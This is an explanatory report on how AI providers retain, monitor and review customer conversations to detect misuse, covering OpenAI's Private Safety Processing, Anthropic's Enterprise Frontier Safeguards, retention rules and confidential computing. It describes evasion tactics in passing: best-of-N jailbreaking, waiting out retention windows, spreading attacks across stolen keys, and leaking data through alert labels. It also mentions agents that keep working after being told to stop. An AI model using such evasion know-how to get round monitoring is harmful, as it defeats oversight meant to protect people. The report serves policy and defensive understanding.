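| Time to respond | Usually seven days for repeated high-risk requests to GPT-5 | Typically a chance to explain or fix the problem, with no stated deadline | Some AWS abuse notices set a deadline |
| What may follow | Loss of access to the model | Suspension or termination | Suspension from a model or from Bedrock |

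AWS customers can ask for more time to review an incident, but only by replying to the notice. A customer that misses the email can lose its service even if it has done nothing else wrong.

### What the deployer's own team has to add

The deployer needs its own log. For each request, the log should record the pupil's code, the question, the answer, any error or moderation score, and the provider's request identifier, which links the deployer's record to the provider's.

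A log can also show that the requests came from outside the company's product. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, an unverified forum post, a company says OpenAI closed its account and rejected its appeal without explaining what it had found. The company suspects that someone stole one of its API keys, the passwords that let software use its account. If OpenAI had supplied the identifiers of the flagged requests, the company could have looked for them in its log. If the log was complete and none of them were in it, that would be good evidence that someone had used the key outside the company's product.

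Users need a way to report problems. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends an email address or a form that a person monitors. In the homework app, a teacher might report that the model told a pupil how to hide an injury from her parents. Classifiers may have missed that answer, and the provider has no direct contact with the teacher.

The team should also know whom to contact at the provider before anything goes wrong. Small customers may have only a support form, but a business that depends on a model could ask for a named contact in its contract. The provider's notices should go to a mailbox that several people check, because the address on the account may belong to someone who is away or has left the company.

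The deployer understands its business better than the provider does. AWS acknowledges that safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need, such as police analysts' need to review threats. The homework company could tell its contact that chemical warfare is on the history syllabus. The provider shouldn't exempt the app for that reason, since a dangerous pupil could use the same excuse, but its reviewers would know what to look for.

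Finally, the two companies need to agree who acts first, or each may wait for the other. The company that has the necessary information and can act fastest should usually go first:

| What has happened | Who should act first | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil seems to be in immediate danger | Deployer | Contact the emergency services or the school's child protection lead |
| One pupil keeps asking for help to hurt people | Deployer, if it knows who the pupil is | Suspend access, save the record and assess the danger |
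| Someone has stolen an API key | Deployer | Revoke the key, then investigate |
| The model gives dangerous answers to ordinary questions | Deployer | Switch off the feature and send examples to the provider |
| The provider sees similar requests from several businesses | Provider | Block the requests and warn the businesses |

The deployer comes first in most of these cases because it knows the user and controls the product. Only the provider can spot the last one, since the homework company can't see what other businesses' users are asking.

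The agreement should also cover reports required by law. OpenAI makes customers who have opted out of its ordinary logging responsible for their users' compliance with its policies and for any legally required reporting. AWS may report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, but it tells customers that they may have legal duties of their own. So the homework company can't assume that a report from its provider fulfills the company's own duty.

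## How long are records kept, and who may read them?

If the owners of the homework app dispute a warning two months after it arrives, the provider may already have deleted the questions that caused it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if required by law, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. A longer default would help with late disputes, but the provider would also hold all the other pupils' questions for longer.

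### What a longer period makes possible

Some misuse is visible only to a provider that can compare messages from different days. Suppose software queues an account for review when a suspicious request arrives and the record already holds at least two others. If the requests come at random times, the chance that the record holds enough of them depends on the retention period:

| Average gap between suspicious requests | 7 days kept | 30 days kept | 90 days kept |
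|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 16% | 80% | over 99% |
| 30 days | 2% | 26% | 80% |

Keeping records for 30 days instead of 7 makes a big difference for the more active user, while keeping them for 90 days matters mainly for the less active one. Someone who knows how long records are kept can also wait for old requests to expire.

A provider could delete the messages and keep only the classifier scores. Software could still count earlier flags, but a reviewer couldn't check whether the user was a crime writer, and engineers couldn't run an improved classifier on the old messages.

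Late reports require providers to keep records for much longer. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting, and could give the conversations to the RCMP only because it still had them. OpenAI also couldn't re-examine a year of flagged messages, as Canada's AI minister requested, if it deleted them after a month. Appeals are easier to plan for because a provider can keep the disputed conversation until the appeal ends and let the rest expire.

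### What can go wrong with stored conversations

If the hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day kept them all for 30 days, a thief who copied everything would get 3 billion conversations, or 9 billion if the service kept them for 90 days. Almost all would be harmless to other people, but many would contain things the users had told nobody else. Employees could also misuse the records, for example by looking up a former partner.

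A court can also make a provider keep conversations that the provider had promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, which the newspaper and other publishers wanted as evidence. Business Today's *Anthropic to use Claude conversations for AI training unless users opt out* (2025) describes the order as covering all consumer conversations indefinitely, including deleted ones. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. Brad Lightcap, then its chief operating officer, called the order "a sweeping and unnecessary demand".

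OpenAI said that the order also covered ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, though the ones OpenAI had already preserved remained available for the lawsuit. For about four and a half months, consumers who deleted a chat removed it only from their own view. Those chats could still be stolen or obtained through a later court order, although this order didn't give them to the newspaper. Businesses with zero data retention avoided this risk because OpenAI hadn't stored their prompts and responses.

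### Current retention periods

Retention periods now depend on the product, the contract and whether software has flagged the content. Anthropic explains its retention terms for consumers in *How long do you store my data?* and for businesses in *How long do you store my organization's data?* Microsoft describes who may read prompts stored in Azure but doesn't say how long it keeps them. Singh (2025), answering a customer's question on Microsoft's behalf in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, said it keeps them for up to 30 days. Google publishes one period for its Gemini API, while Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* gives a different one for its business customers.

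| Service | Ordinary content | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Up to 30 days | Longer if necessary to prevent harm or obey the law |
| OpenAI API, Modified Abuse Monitoring | None in the abuse monitoring log, though some features still store data | OpenAI keeps images and files that may be CSAM |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | None in the log, and fewer features store data | OpenAI keeps images and files that may be CSAM |
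| OpenAI API, Safety Retention | As under the customer's existing arrangement | OpenAI may keep it and have people read it |
| Azure, default | Up to 30 days, according to Singh | Authorised employees may read it |
| Anthropic, consumer plans | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years, and scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years, and scores up to 7 years |
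| Anthropic, Claude for Work | Until the customer deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years, and scores up to 7 years |
| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | Authorised employees may read it |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No abuse monitoring log | Up to 90 days |

Some of OpenAI's features aren't eligible for zero data retention and may keep data even when a customer has switched it on. One of them stores conversations until someone deletes them. People also review images that OpenAI's scan flags as possible CSAM, so a false match could lead a reviewer to see a children's clinic's photograph, even though OpenAI had agreed to store none of the clinic's data.

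If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can impose Safety Retention by telling a customer in writing that a particular model no longer comes with zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring. It may then keep the content that its classifiers flag, while harmless requests still leave no prompts or responses in the log. This compromise protects most of the customer's privacy, but it would help little against an operation like GTG-1002, whose separate tasks looked legitimate, because investigators would find only the pieces that a classifier had flagged.

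Anthropic's two-year period starts with an automated flag, which may be wrong. In the earlier example of a single lightweight check, more than 99 per cent of the flags were false. A provider that kept every conversation flagged by such a check for two years would mostly be keeping innocent people's conversations. A fairer rule would return a conversation to the ordinary retention period once a reviewer dismissed the flag. Scores are kept for seven years, but after two years nobody can reopen the conversation to check whether the score was right.

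Google Cloud has raised the limit on how long it may keep suspicious prompts from 30 days, the figure it gave in September 2025, to 90 days. The 90-day limit applies to customers on Google's standard online terms, while those with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. A small business may therefore be monitored more than a large bank only because the bank had lawyers to negotiate with Google.

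### Which controls stop staff from misusing the records

If an employee of a cloud company wanted to read what his former wife types into her employer's chatbot, Microsoft's rules for Azure would put several obstacles in his way.

Reviewers can open content only if the monitoring system has flagged it or it belongs to a pattern of use that looks abusive. This prevents idle browsing. For example, a reviewer couldn't read his former wife's ordinary messages. The protection would be weak if he could flag her messages himself, so whoever raises a flag shouldn't also approve access.

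The second obstacle is approval, since the employee would have to give his manager a reason. He also couldn't search for a name, because reviewers retrieve records by request identifier. Granting access only when a reviewer needs it also limits the damage if an outsider steals a password, because the password doesn't open any records without a current approval.

Microsoft's reviewers work on secured workstations, which are computers set aside for sensitive tasks. These usually restrict web browsing, email and outside software. The restrictions make it harder for a reviewer to copy conversations off the machine or for malicious software to get in, but someone could still photograph the screen.

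For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are there too. This keeps European customers' flagged messages away from staff in countries with weaker privacy laws, but it limits only where people read the messages. If a customer chooses Azure's "Global" option, software may process prompts in any region that runs the model, although Microsoft still stores the data in the region the customer selected.

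*Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes how Anthropic handles retained conversations with its most capable models. By default, none of its staff can read them. When software flags a conversation, a small set of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they can't alter records every access. A reviewer could still misuse that access but couldn't erase the record of it. The misuse may never be caught unless someone outside the review team checks the log.

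Customers can't check most of this themselves. On Azure, however, they can check whether Microsoft has stopped storing their prompts for abuse monitoring. If it has, the account's settings include an entry called "ContentLogging" with the value "false". If storage is still on, the entry doesn't appear. Anthropic offers eligible organisations audit logs of its staff's access and the option to use their own encryption keys. Google Cloud doesn't encrypt its abuse monitoring logs with customers' keys, so a business can't make those logs unreadable by withdrawing its key.

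### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Controls like these didn't satisfy many businesses when Anthropic made retention compulsory. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners may use, and Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same model with extra safeguards. From that day Anthropic required all prompts and responses for both to be kept for 30 days, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrode existing zero data retention agreements and had no opt-out. Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their chats.

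Anthropic gave two main reasons. One was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. The other was larger campaigns, such as espionage or data extortion, which Anthropic can detect only by comparing many requests. According to Forrester, Anthropic also wanted to use the data to reduce false alarms from its safeguards, and promised not to train new Claude models on it.

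These reasons support different retention periods. Software can send several hundred variations of a prompt within minutes, so a record of the last day would probably expose most best-of-N attacks. Detecting a patient espionage group might take weeks of records. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argues that it has to store data "for a meaningful period of time". Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that the company doesn't claim to need 30 days specifically, so the case for keeping some records is much stronger than the case for keeping them for exactly 30 days.

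The rule quickly drew objections. On 10 June, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, the worry was that flagged material could include customer data, which a rival company could access during an investigation. Microsoft also keeps Azure customers' prompts, but those customers have chosen Microsoft to hold their data and might not know that an employee had pasted some of it into Claude.

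Regulated businesses had more specific problems. A bank that let Anthropic store sensitive data would have to notify its customers, change contracts and meet its own rules on storage and auditing. Some firms also have strict limits on who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or information that could move a share price. A law firm working on a secret merger, for example, would object to even a careful reviewer at Anthropic reading its files. Anthropic says these customers generally accepted the need for monitoring but wanted their own trained staff to read whatever it flagged.

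Anthropic had predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The company also worried that competitors wouldn't follow. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced its own form of zero data retention in August.

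On 1 September Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as a temporary measure until it could offer a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. An early version of that system followed on 23 November. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change, since 30-day retention remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the exemption to Fable 5.2, released in November, but limits it to customers' own internal business applications, with some exceptions for products built on Claude. Real-time classifiers still check the traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if a customer misuses it.

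The exemption makes it harder to argue that using these models safely always requires retention. The eligible businesses may be less likely than an anonymous customer to plan an attack, but criminals can steal a business's credentials. Anthropic says this has happened and is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. If someone had stolen a bank's API key during the exemption, the bank would have had to spot most of the signs in its own records.

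### Reading chats to improve the model

Some people at AI companies read chats for reasons unrelated to safety. In September 2026 the technology site 404 Media reported on Project Lily, in which OpenAI pays contractors to judge ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI hired hundreds of them at a reported rate of over $50 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. The contractors read real conversations and mark down answers that don't address the question, use too many emojis, flatter or patronise the user, or claim human experiences.

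OpenAI removes usernames and tries to anonymise the chats, but it admitted to 404 Media that some personal data may get through. Reviewers also reportedly see a summary of the user's "memories", which can include their interests and perhaps their location.

This work is separate from safety review and should follow different rules. Safety reviewers read a conversation because something in it suggested danger, and they may need to trace it to an account. Project Lily reviewers only need examples of good and bad answers, so the company could leave out any particular chat without putting anyone at risk. It therefore has no good reason to override a user who objects.

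OpenAI uses consumers' chats for improvement by default, but consumers can turn this setting off. The setting is off by default for Enterprise, Business and educational customers. Turning it off doesn't affect chats that OpenAI has already collected, and it probably doesn't end safety monitoring. OpenAI doesn't train its models on API data unless a customer opts in, but it still keeps abuse monitoring logs of that data by default.

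The two purposes overlap when a company trains its safety tools. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* has allowed it to use flagged conversations to train models for its trust and safety team, even if the user hasn't agreed to training. Google doesn't train models on its Gemini API abuse logs, except the models it uses to enforce its policies. These exceptions are defensible because a team can't correct a classifier without examples of its mistakes, but they should cover only the tools that need them.

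Anthropic further mixed safety and commercial uses of data in August 2025, when it asked consumers to allow training on their chats. Business Today reports that the company promised more accurate detection of harmful content and fewer false flags, along with better coding and reasoning. If users agreed, Anthropic would keep their data for up to five years. Users could not allow training for safety alone, and the setting was on by default.

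### What data protection law requires

Under the purpose limitation rule in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must state why it collects personal data and may not then use it for an incompatible purpose. A provider that keeps chats to detect attacks can't also use them to judge emoji use unless it has told users about that second purpose and has a separate legal justification for it.

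American rules depend more on whether a company has misled people. Business Today reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, had warned AI companies they could face enforcement if they hid policy changes in "legalese, fine print, or buried hyperlinks". That warning is about telling users of policy changes and doesn't settle how much safety monitoring is acceptable.

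The GDPR calls the legal justification for processing personal data a lawful basis. Consent works badly for safety monitoring because the people a provider most needs to monitor would refuse. A legal duty can justify some reports to the authorities, but it doesn't cover every kind of misuse a provider looks for. Providers are therefore more likely to rely on legitimate interests. They must show that they need the data for a genuine interest, such as preventing fraud or violence, and that users' rights don't outweigh that interest. Users can object, and the provider must then show compelling grounds to continue.

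Keeping or reading conversations about suicide is harder to justify because they reveal health information, which the GDPR protects more strictly. A legitimate interest isn't enough, and the provider needs a further condition, such as explicit consent or a public interest recognised in legislation. It may also use the data to save a life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. That might cover a user who has taken an overdose and stopped replying, but it doesn't easily cover software that checks everyone's messages for signs of distress.

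Data minimisation requires a provider to use no more personal data than it needs for its purpose. In the rifle example, this would support showing the reviewer the earlier refusals and warnings first and leaving unrelated chats closed. A related principle, storage limitation, requires the provider to keep personal data no longer than it needs to. The GDPR sets no number of days, so a provider has to justify its own. Keeping ordinary traffic for thirty days is fairly easy to justify if the provider actually searches it for connected attacks. Keeping the score from a flag that a reviewer dismissed for six years is much harder to justify, because the conversation is gone and the score can only count against someone who did nothing wrong.

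## Can misuse be detected in data the provider's staff cannot read?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed a system for businesses that accept automated monitoring but don't want the provider's staff to read their records. Software compares a business's requests over time, but the provider's staff can't open them.

Some record still has to exist. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. The designs therefore differ mainly in where the record is kept and who can unlock it.

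### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026). Suppose a payroll company uses this system with zero data retention. The company's software sends a prompt, the model answers, and OpenAI's usual automated checks examine the exchange. The content stays in storage that the company controls.

OpenAI's automated system then examines related exchanges together. It is meant to detect people who repeatedly probe the model's safeguards, coordinate several accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. It is also meant to flag an agent that keeps working after the user has told it to stop.

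If the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity. The payroll company gets the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. OpenAI can restrict the company's access based on that category and severity, but its staff can't open the flagged content. To appeal, the company chooses which records to show OpenAI. The usual exception for images that may be CSAM still applies.

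OpenAI's documentation now lists this arrangement alongside a second one called Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off", and refers customers to a technical white paper for details. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs on its infrastructure. OpenAI can impose this on a customer for a particular model by giving advance written notice. A business that had chosen zero data retention might therefore be able to use a new model only if OpenAI stores its data.

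OpenAI has been less clear about who can unlock those logs. In August it said that customers would control the keys to content it stored and that its staff would have no copy. In its documentation, OpenAI says that the logs are encrypted and that people won't review them unless the law requires it, but it doesn't say who holds the keys. If only the customer can unlock the logs, OpenAI would need the customer's help to obey such a legal demand. Otherwise, the customer is relying on OpenAI to follow its own rules on review. A business should find out who holds the keys before it agrees to this arrangement.

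Whether the provider has users' conversations could matter in court. The New York Times' lawsuit has compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI can't hand over conversations it doesn't have, although a court could still order the customer to produce them.

Private Retention may also leave gaps in the record. OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. If OpenAI sampled one request in ten, an attack divided into 40 ordinary-looking tasks would leave only about four in the log. Private Retention also covers fewer services than zero data retention does. The main text interfaces are eligible, but those for generating images and speech aren't.

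### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), became available to eligible customers as a public beta in November. If the payroll company used Claude with EFS, the company would keep its prompts and responses in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copies.

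The payroll company has to keep the records for 30 days. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data. The scans cover a rolling window that adds new exchanges as old ones drop out. Anthropic says the scans check for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials.

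When the software finds possible misuse, it creates a Safety Case, a term OpenAI also uses for some of its notices to businesses. Abdullahi says Anthropic's version contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. Anthropic gets an alert and some metadata but can't open the transcripts, so the payroll company's security team looks them up, reads them and reports back.

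The keys also let the customer monitor how Anthropic uses them. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the key sits in the customer's own key service, and that the cloud provider logs every operation Anthropic performs with it. The payroll company could compare this log with the scans it expects and withdraw the key if something looked wrong. However, the log wouldn't show what happened to the text after Anthropic's software decrypted it.

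Customers choose each part of EFS separately. A business could manage its own keys but leave the storage to Anthropic, or use its own storage without asking for fully automated review. So clients of a supplier that "uses EFS" can't tell from that alone whether Anthropic's staff could read their data. An industry group quoted in Anthropic's announcement says that eight of its members helped define when a person may look at the data, but the announcement doesn't include those conditions.

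The table assumes that an EFS customer has switched on every part:

| | OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI, Private Retention | Anthropic, EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure | The customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer, according to the August preview, but the documentation doesn't say | Customer |
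| What the software analyses | Related exchanges | Flagged content and a sample of requests | A rolling window of traffic, which the customer keeps for 30 days |
| What the provider receives | Category and severity | Category and severity | An alert and metadata |
| What the customer receives | Full alert | Full alert | A Safety Case that identifies the flagged transcripts |
| Who reads flagged content | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, in their own records | Customer's staff |
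| How OpenAI or Anthropic learns more | The customer shares content | The customer shares content | The customer's team reports what it found |

In August, Gogia described the two companies' approaches as quite different, because Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. With EFS, Anthropic has largely adopted OpenAI's approach.

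### How hardware could enforce the promise

Encrypted storage solves only part of the problem. Software has to decrypt the records before it can search them for an attack. The readable text is then in a computer's memory, where an administrator or an intruder with enough access could copy it. The text is exposed in the same way while the model answers the original request, wherever the record goes afterwards.

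Confidential computing is designed to protect data at that point. The processor runs a program in a trusted execution environment, an area isolated from everything else on the machine, and encrypts the memory the program uses. According to *How Confidential Computing Works*, a set of technical notes, even system administrators can't read the data inside.

A customer can't inspect any of this directly, so it needs remote attestation, which lets the hardware prove what software it is running. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved version. It sends its data, or the key to its stored data, only if the signature is valid and the hashes match. If someone had altered the program to copy transcripts, the hash would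 be different and the customer's computer would send neither.

A small company called sol pbc makes a journal app that can send work to an AI model on Microsoft's cloud. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), before sending anything, the app checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, evidence from the NVIDIA graphics chip, and a signed statement of what the machine booted. It also rejects processors whose firmware is too old. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The values it expects are part of its open-source code, so the company can't change them without visibly releasing a new version. The company admits that its system still has gaps.

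Attestation proves which program is running, but not that it is harmless. A program that emailed every transcript to the provider would pass the check if the customer had approved it. Someone therefore has to inspect the code, which is awkward for abuse detection because publishing a classifier would help attackers evade it.

A provider could get around this by publishing only an outer program that controls what leaves the sealed area, and keeping the classifier secret inside it. If the outer program could release only one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels per alert, each alert would carry at most log₂(16 × 4) = 6 bits. Even a classifier rigged to leak text would need 1,000 alerts to release 750 bytes, or roughly 120 words. It might leak a little more through the timing of the alerts, so the outer program would have to control that too.

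Updates are also difficult because customers have to approve a new hash for every version, yet a team that discovers a new kind of attack may want to change its detection software the same day. Sai Deep Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, which builds privacy infrastructure. In a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists software updates among the problems with these designs, along with appeals, incidents and the question of whom customers still have to trust. The LessWrong essay partly answers the last question. According to the essay, Apple, Google and Meta already run AI systems of this kind, but their users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself.

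Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's September one mentions confidential computing or attestation. The companies may still use them, but the protections they describe are customer-controlled storage, customer-held keys and limits on what staff receive. Tetali describes the hardware methods as still being explored. Metz reports that OpenAI is also in the early stages of testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them. Anthropic has the cloud service run its scanning software, which puts another company between its employees and the data. But the customer then has to trust Amazon or Google instead of checking an attestation signature.

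### A stolen key

The payroll company normally uses the model during office hours to answer questions about payslips. Suppose one of its developers accidentally publishes its API key, and a thief uses the key to attack a chain of dental clinics over nine nights. He asks the model to list the clinics' computers, test some passwords and sort the files he has copied. Each request could come from someone paid to protect the clinics.

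The case is plausible. Abdullahi cites a September Anthropic report on an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which the attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

With ordinary retention, the provider's software could detect a change in the account's behaviour. A reviewer would read the conversations, see the clinics' name and disable the key. The provider could then warn both the payroll company and the clinics, and search for the same activity under other customers' keys.

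With zero data retention and no analysis across exchanges, perhaps nobody would notice the misuse, though a classifier might catch one of the requests or the payroll company might notice an unexpected bill.

With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's software would find the pattern in the payroll company's own storage, and OpenAI might see only a label such as "cyber misuse, high severity". The payroll company's security staff would see the requests and know at once that no colleague was testing a dentist's passwords at 3 a.m. A reviewer at OpenAI would take longer to be sure, because the company might have a security business that OpenAI didn't know about.

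EFS would work in much the same way, and it is designed to find stolen credentials, among other things. The security team would open the flagged transcripts, revoke the key and tell Anthropic that the attack was real.

| | Who notices | Who can read what happened | Who can stop it | Who can warn the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retention | Provider's software | Provider, and the payroll company if it kept logs | Either company | Either company |
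| Zero data retention, each exchange checked alone | Possibly nobody | Payroll company, if it kept logs | Either company, once it knows | Payroll company |
| Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | OpenAI's software | Payroll company | Either company | Payroll company |
| Private Retention | OpenAI's software, if the log holds enough of the requests | Payroll company, if it kept logs | Either company | Payroll company |
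| EFS | Anthropic's software | Payroll company | Either company | Payroll company |

The clinics are worse off under all the private designs. Only the company that lost the key can read their names in the transcripts, and it may not warn them because it is embarrassed or afraid of a lawsuit. A provider could require customers by contract to warn identifiable victims within a day.

The business may also read the alert too late. If it arrived on a Friday night and nobody read it until Monday, the thief could use the key for another three nights unless the provider suspended it without seeing any of the requests. Suspending one key for a few hours does little harm compared with a break-in, so a business could agree to this in advance for the most severe alerts.

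A more careful thief might split the work evenly among keys from five businesses. Both companies say they want to detect activity spread over several accounts, but neither says in its announcement whether the software can combine content from different customers. If it can't, the provider would have to connect the keys through metadata, such as an internet address that all the requests share.

The thief might also get into the payroll company's cloud account, where the records are. He could then delete the evidence or read the alerts about himself. The company should therefore keep the records in a separate account that its developers can't change.

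### When the customer is the attacker

These designs work best when the customer is a victim. If the payroll company were a front for criminals, they would receive the full alert and could use it to work out which requests the software had detected. With EFS, the criminals would also be the ones who read the transcripts and report back to Anthropic, so they could call every case a false alarm.

The companies have some protection against this. Both limit their systems to eligible customers, so criminals can't sign up anonymously, though they may pass the checks or work for an approved business. The provider also learns about the alert independently of the customer and can act on it. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention and read what its classifiers flag, but it has to notify the customer first, which gives a guilty customer time to leave.

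A dishonest customer might also alter or delete its records before showing them to the provider in an appeal. The provider could guard against this by keeping a hash of each exchange, with a random value included so that nobody could work out short messages by guessing. The provider couldn't read the conversation from the hash, but it could check whether a transcript the customer later produced was the original. Neither announcement describes such a check.

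### Is a label enough for a ban?

Suppose a provider has 10,000 business customers, and thieves are using the keys of ten of them. The software detects nine of the thefts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other customers, which is about 50 businesses. All 59 flagged customers get the same label, "cyber misuse, high severity", and it is correct for about 15 per cent of them.

If the provider's staff could read the content, they could resolve these cases in about 30 hours, at half an hour each. With only the labels, they could either suspend all 59 customers, cutting off 50 innocent businesses, or wait for the customers to reply. Security companies would probably be over-represented among the innocent businesses because their ordinary work resembles an attack.

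OpenAI says a customer can share content to explain legitimate activity or challenge a decision. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that the company gave few details about how the system would handle false positives. Appealing also requires an innocent customer to give up the privacy it signed up for. A bank might manage with a few redacted extracts, but a law firm may have no right to show its client's documents to OpenAI. An independent reviewer trusted by both sides could read the material instead and report only whether the label was right.

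Until somebody has read the content, a label seems enough to justify pausing an API key or contacting the customer, but not ending the contract. The provider could reasonably go further if the customer ignored repeated alerts, because refusing to investigate is evidence the provider can observe without reading the content.

Software is also harder to improve when nobody at the provider can look at its mistakes. Under EFS, Anthropic would at least learn from customers' reports which cases were false alarms, but not what caused them. Dishonest or careless reports would make even that information unreliable.

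### Who pays for the review?

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider to store, read and transfer the data. Turow told Metz that he expects this cost to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already spend on cloud storage. That is plausible for text. If the payroll company made 100,000 requests a day at 20 kilobytes each, 30 days of records would fill 60 gigabytes, which would cost $1.20 a month to store at an assumed monthly price of two cents per gigabyte. Agents that save screenshots might produce a thousand times as much data. Storing it would still cost only $1,200 a month, although frequent scans could add noticeably to the bill.

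Staff time is likely to cost more. Ten alerts a week at half an hour each would take five hours from people who understand both security and the company's use of AI. A large bank already has such people, and many banks would insist on doing this work themselves, but a company of 12 may have nobody who can tell a stolen key from a badly written script. CBINEWS quotes Gogia as saying zero data retention has moved the burden of investigation, not removed it. He also warns that Private Safety Processing isn't a forensic record, so a business that wants to reconstruct an incident has to keep adequate logs.

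A provider also has less incentive to make its software more precise when false alarms waste the customer's time rather than that of the provider's own reviewers. Customers could restore some of that incentive by asking what share of alerts other customers had confirmed as real.

### Why consumer chats are harder

OpenAI's system doesn't cover ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. EFS is also for businesses, and most people have no cloud account where they could store their chats.

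A bigger obstacle than storage is that, with a consumer account, usually only the suspect can read the flagged content. In the business designs, someone else can read it, such as a security team investigating a colleague or a thief. If software flagged a consumer planning to kill his former wife, the full alert would go to him, and the provider would have only a label that police could do little with. OpenAI's staff reportedly disagreed about Van Rootselaar even after reading her messages, and a category and severity level would have given them far less information.

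OpenAI says in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that it is developing security features to keep users' data private even from its own employees. Its systems may still escalate the most critical risks, including threats to someone's life, for human review. This would differ from its promise to businesses, whose flagged content OpenAI's staff cannot access.

Confidential computing could make such a promise more credible. An attested program could keep conversations locked until a score passed a published threshold, then open only the relevant ones to a reviewer and record the access. Employees couldn't quietly lower the threshold, because the changed program would fail attestation. But a stranger would still read the chats of people the software wrongly flagged, and a threshold high enough to spare most of them could miss the man with the rifle, whose latest conversation was about a sticking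 bolt.

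## What must be reported to regulators and the public?

Outsiders can't see a provider's logs, so they have to judge its trust and safety team by what the law requires the company to report and what it chooses to publish. The laws mostly cover rare disasters, and the published figures are mostly counts of accounts the team banned or reported.

### Which incidents the law covers

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams. These systems must log events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The supplier must also report serious incidents to national authorities. If the homework app graded pupils' exams, it would probably count as high-risk. Its owners would then have to store their own logs, because OpenAI keeps its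 API logs for only about a month by default.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. An ordinary consumer chatbot generally isn't high-risk anyway.

Another part of the Act already covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group. Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

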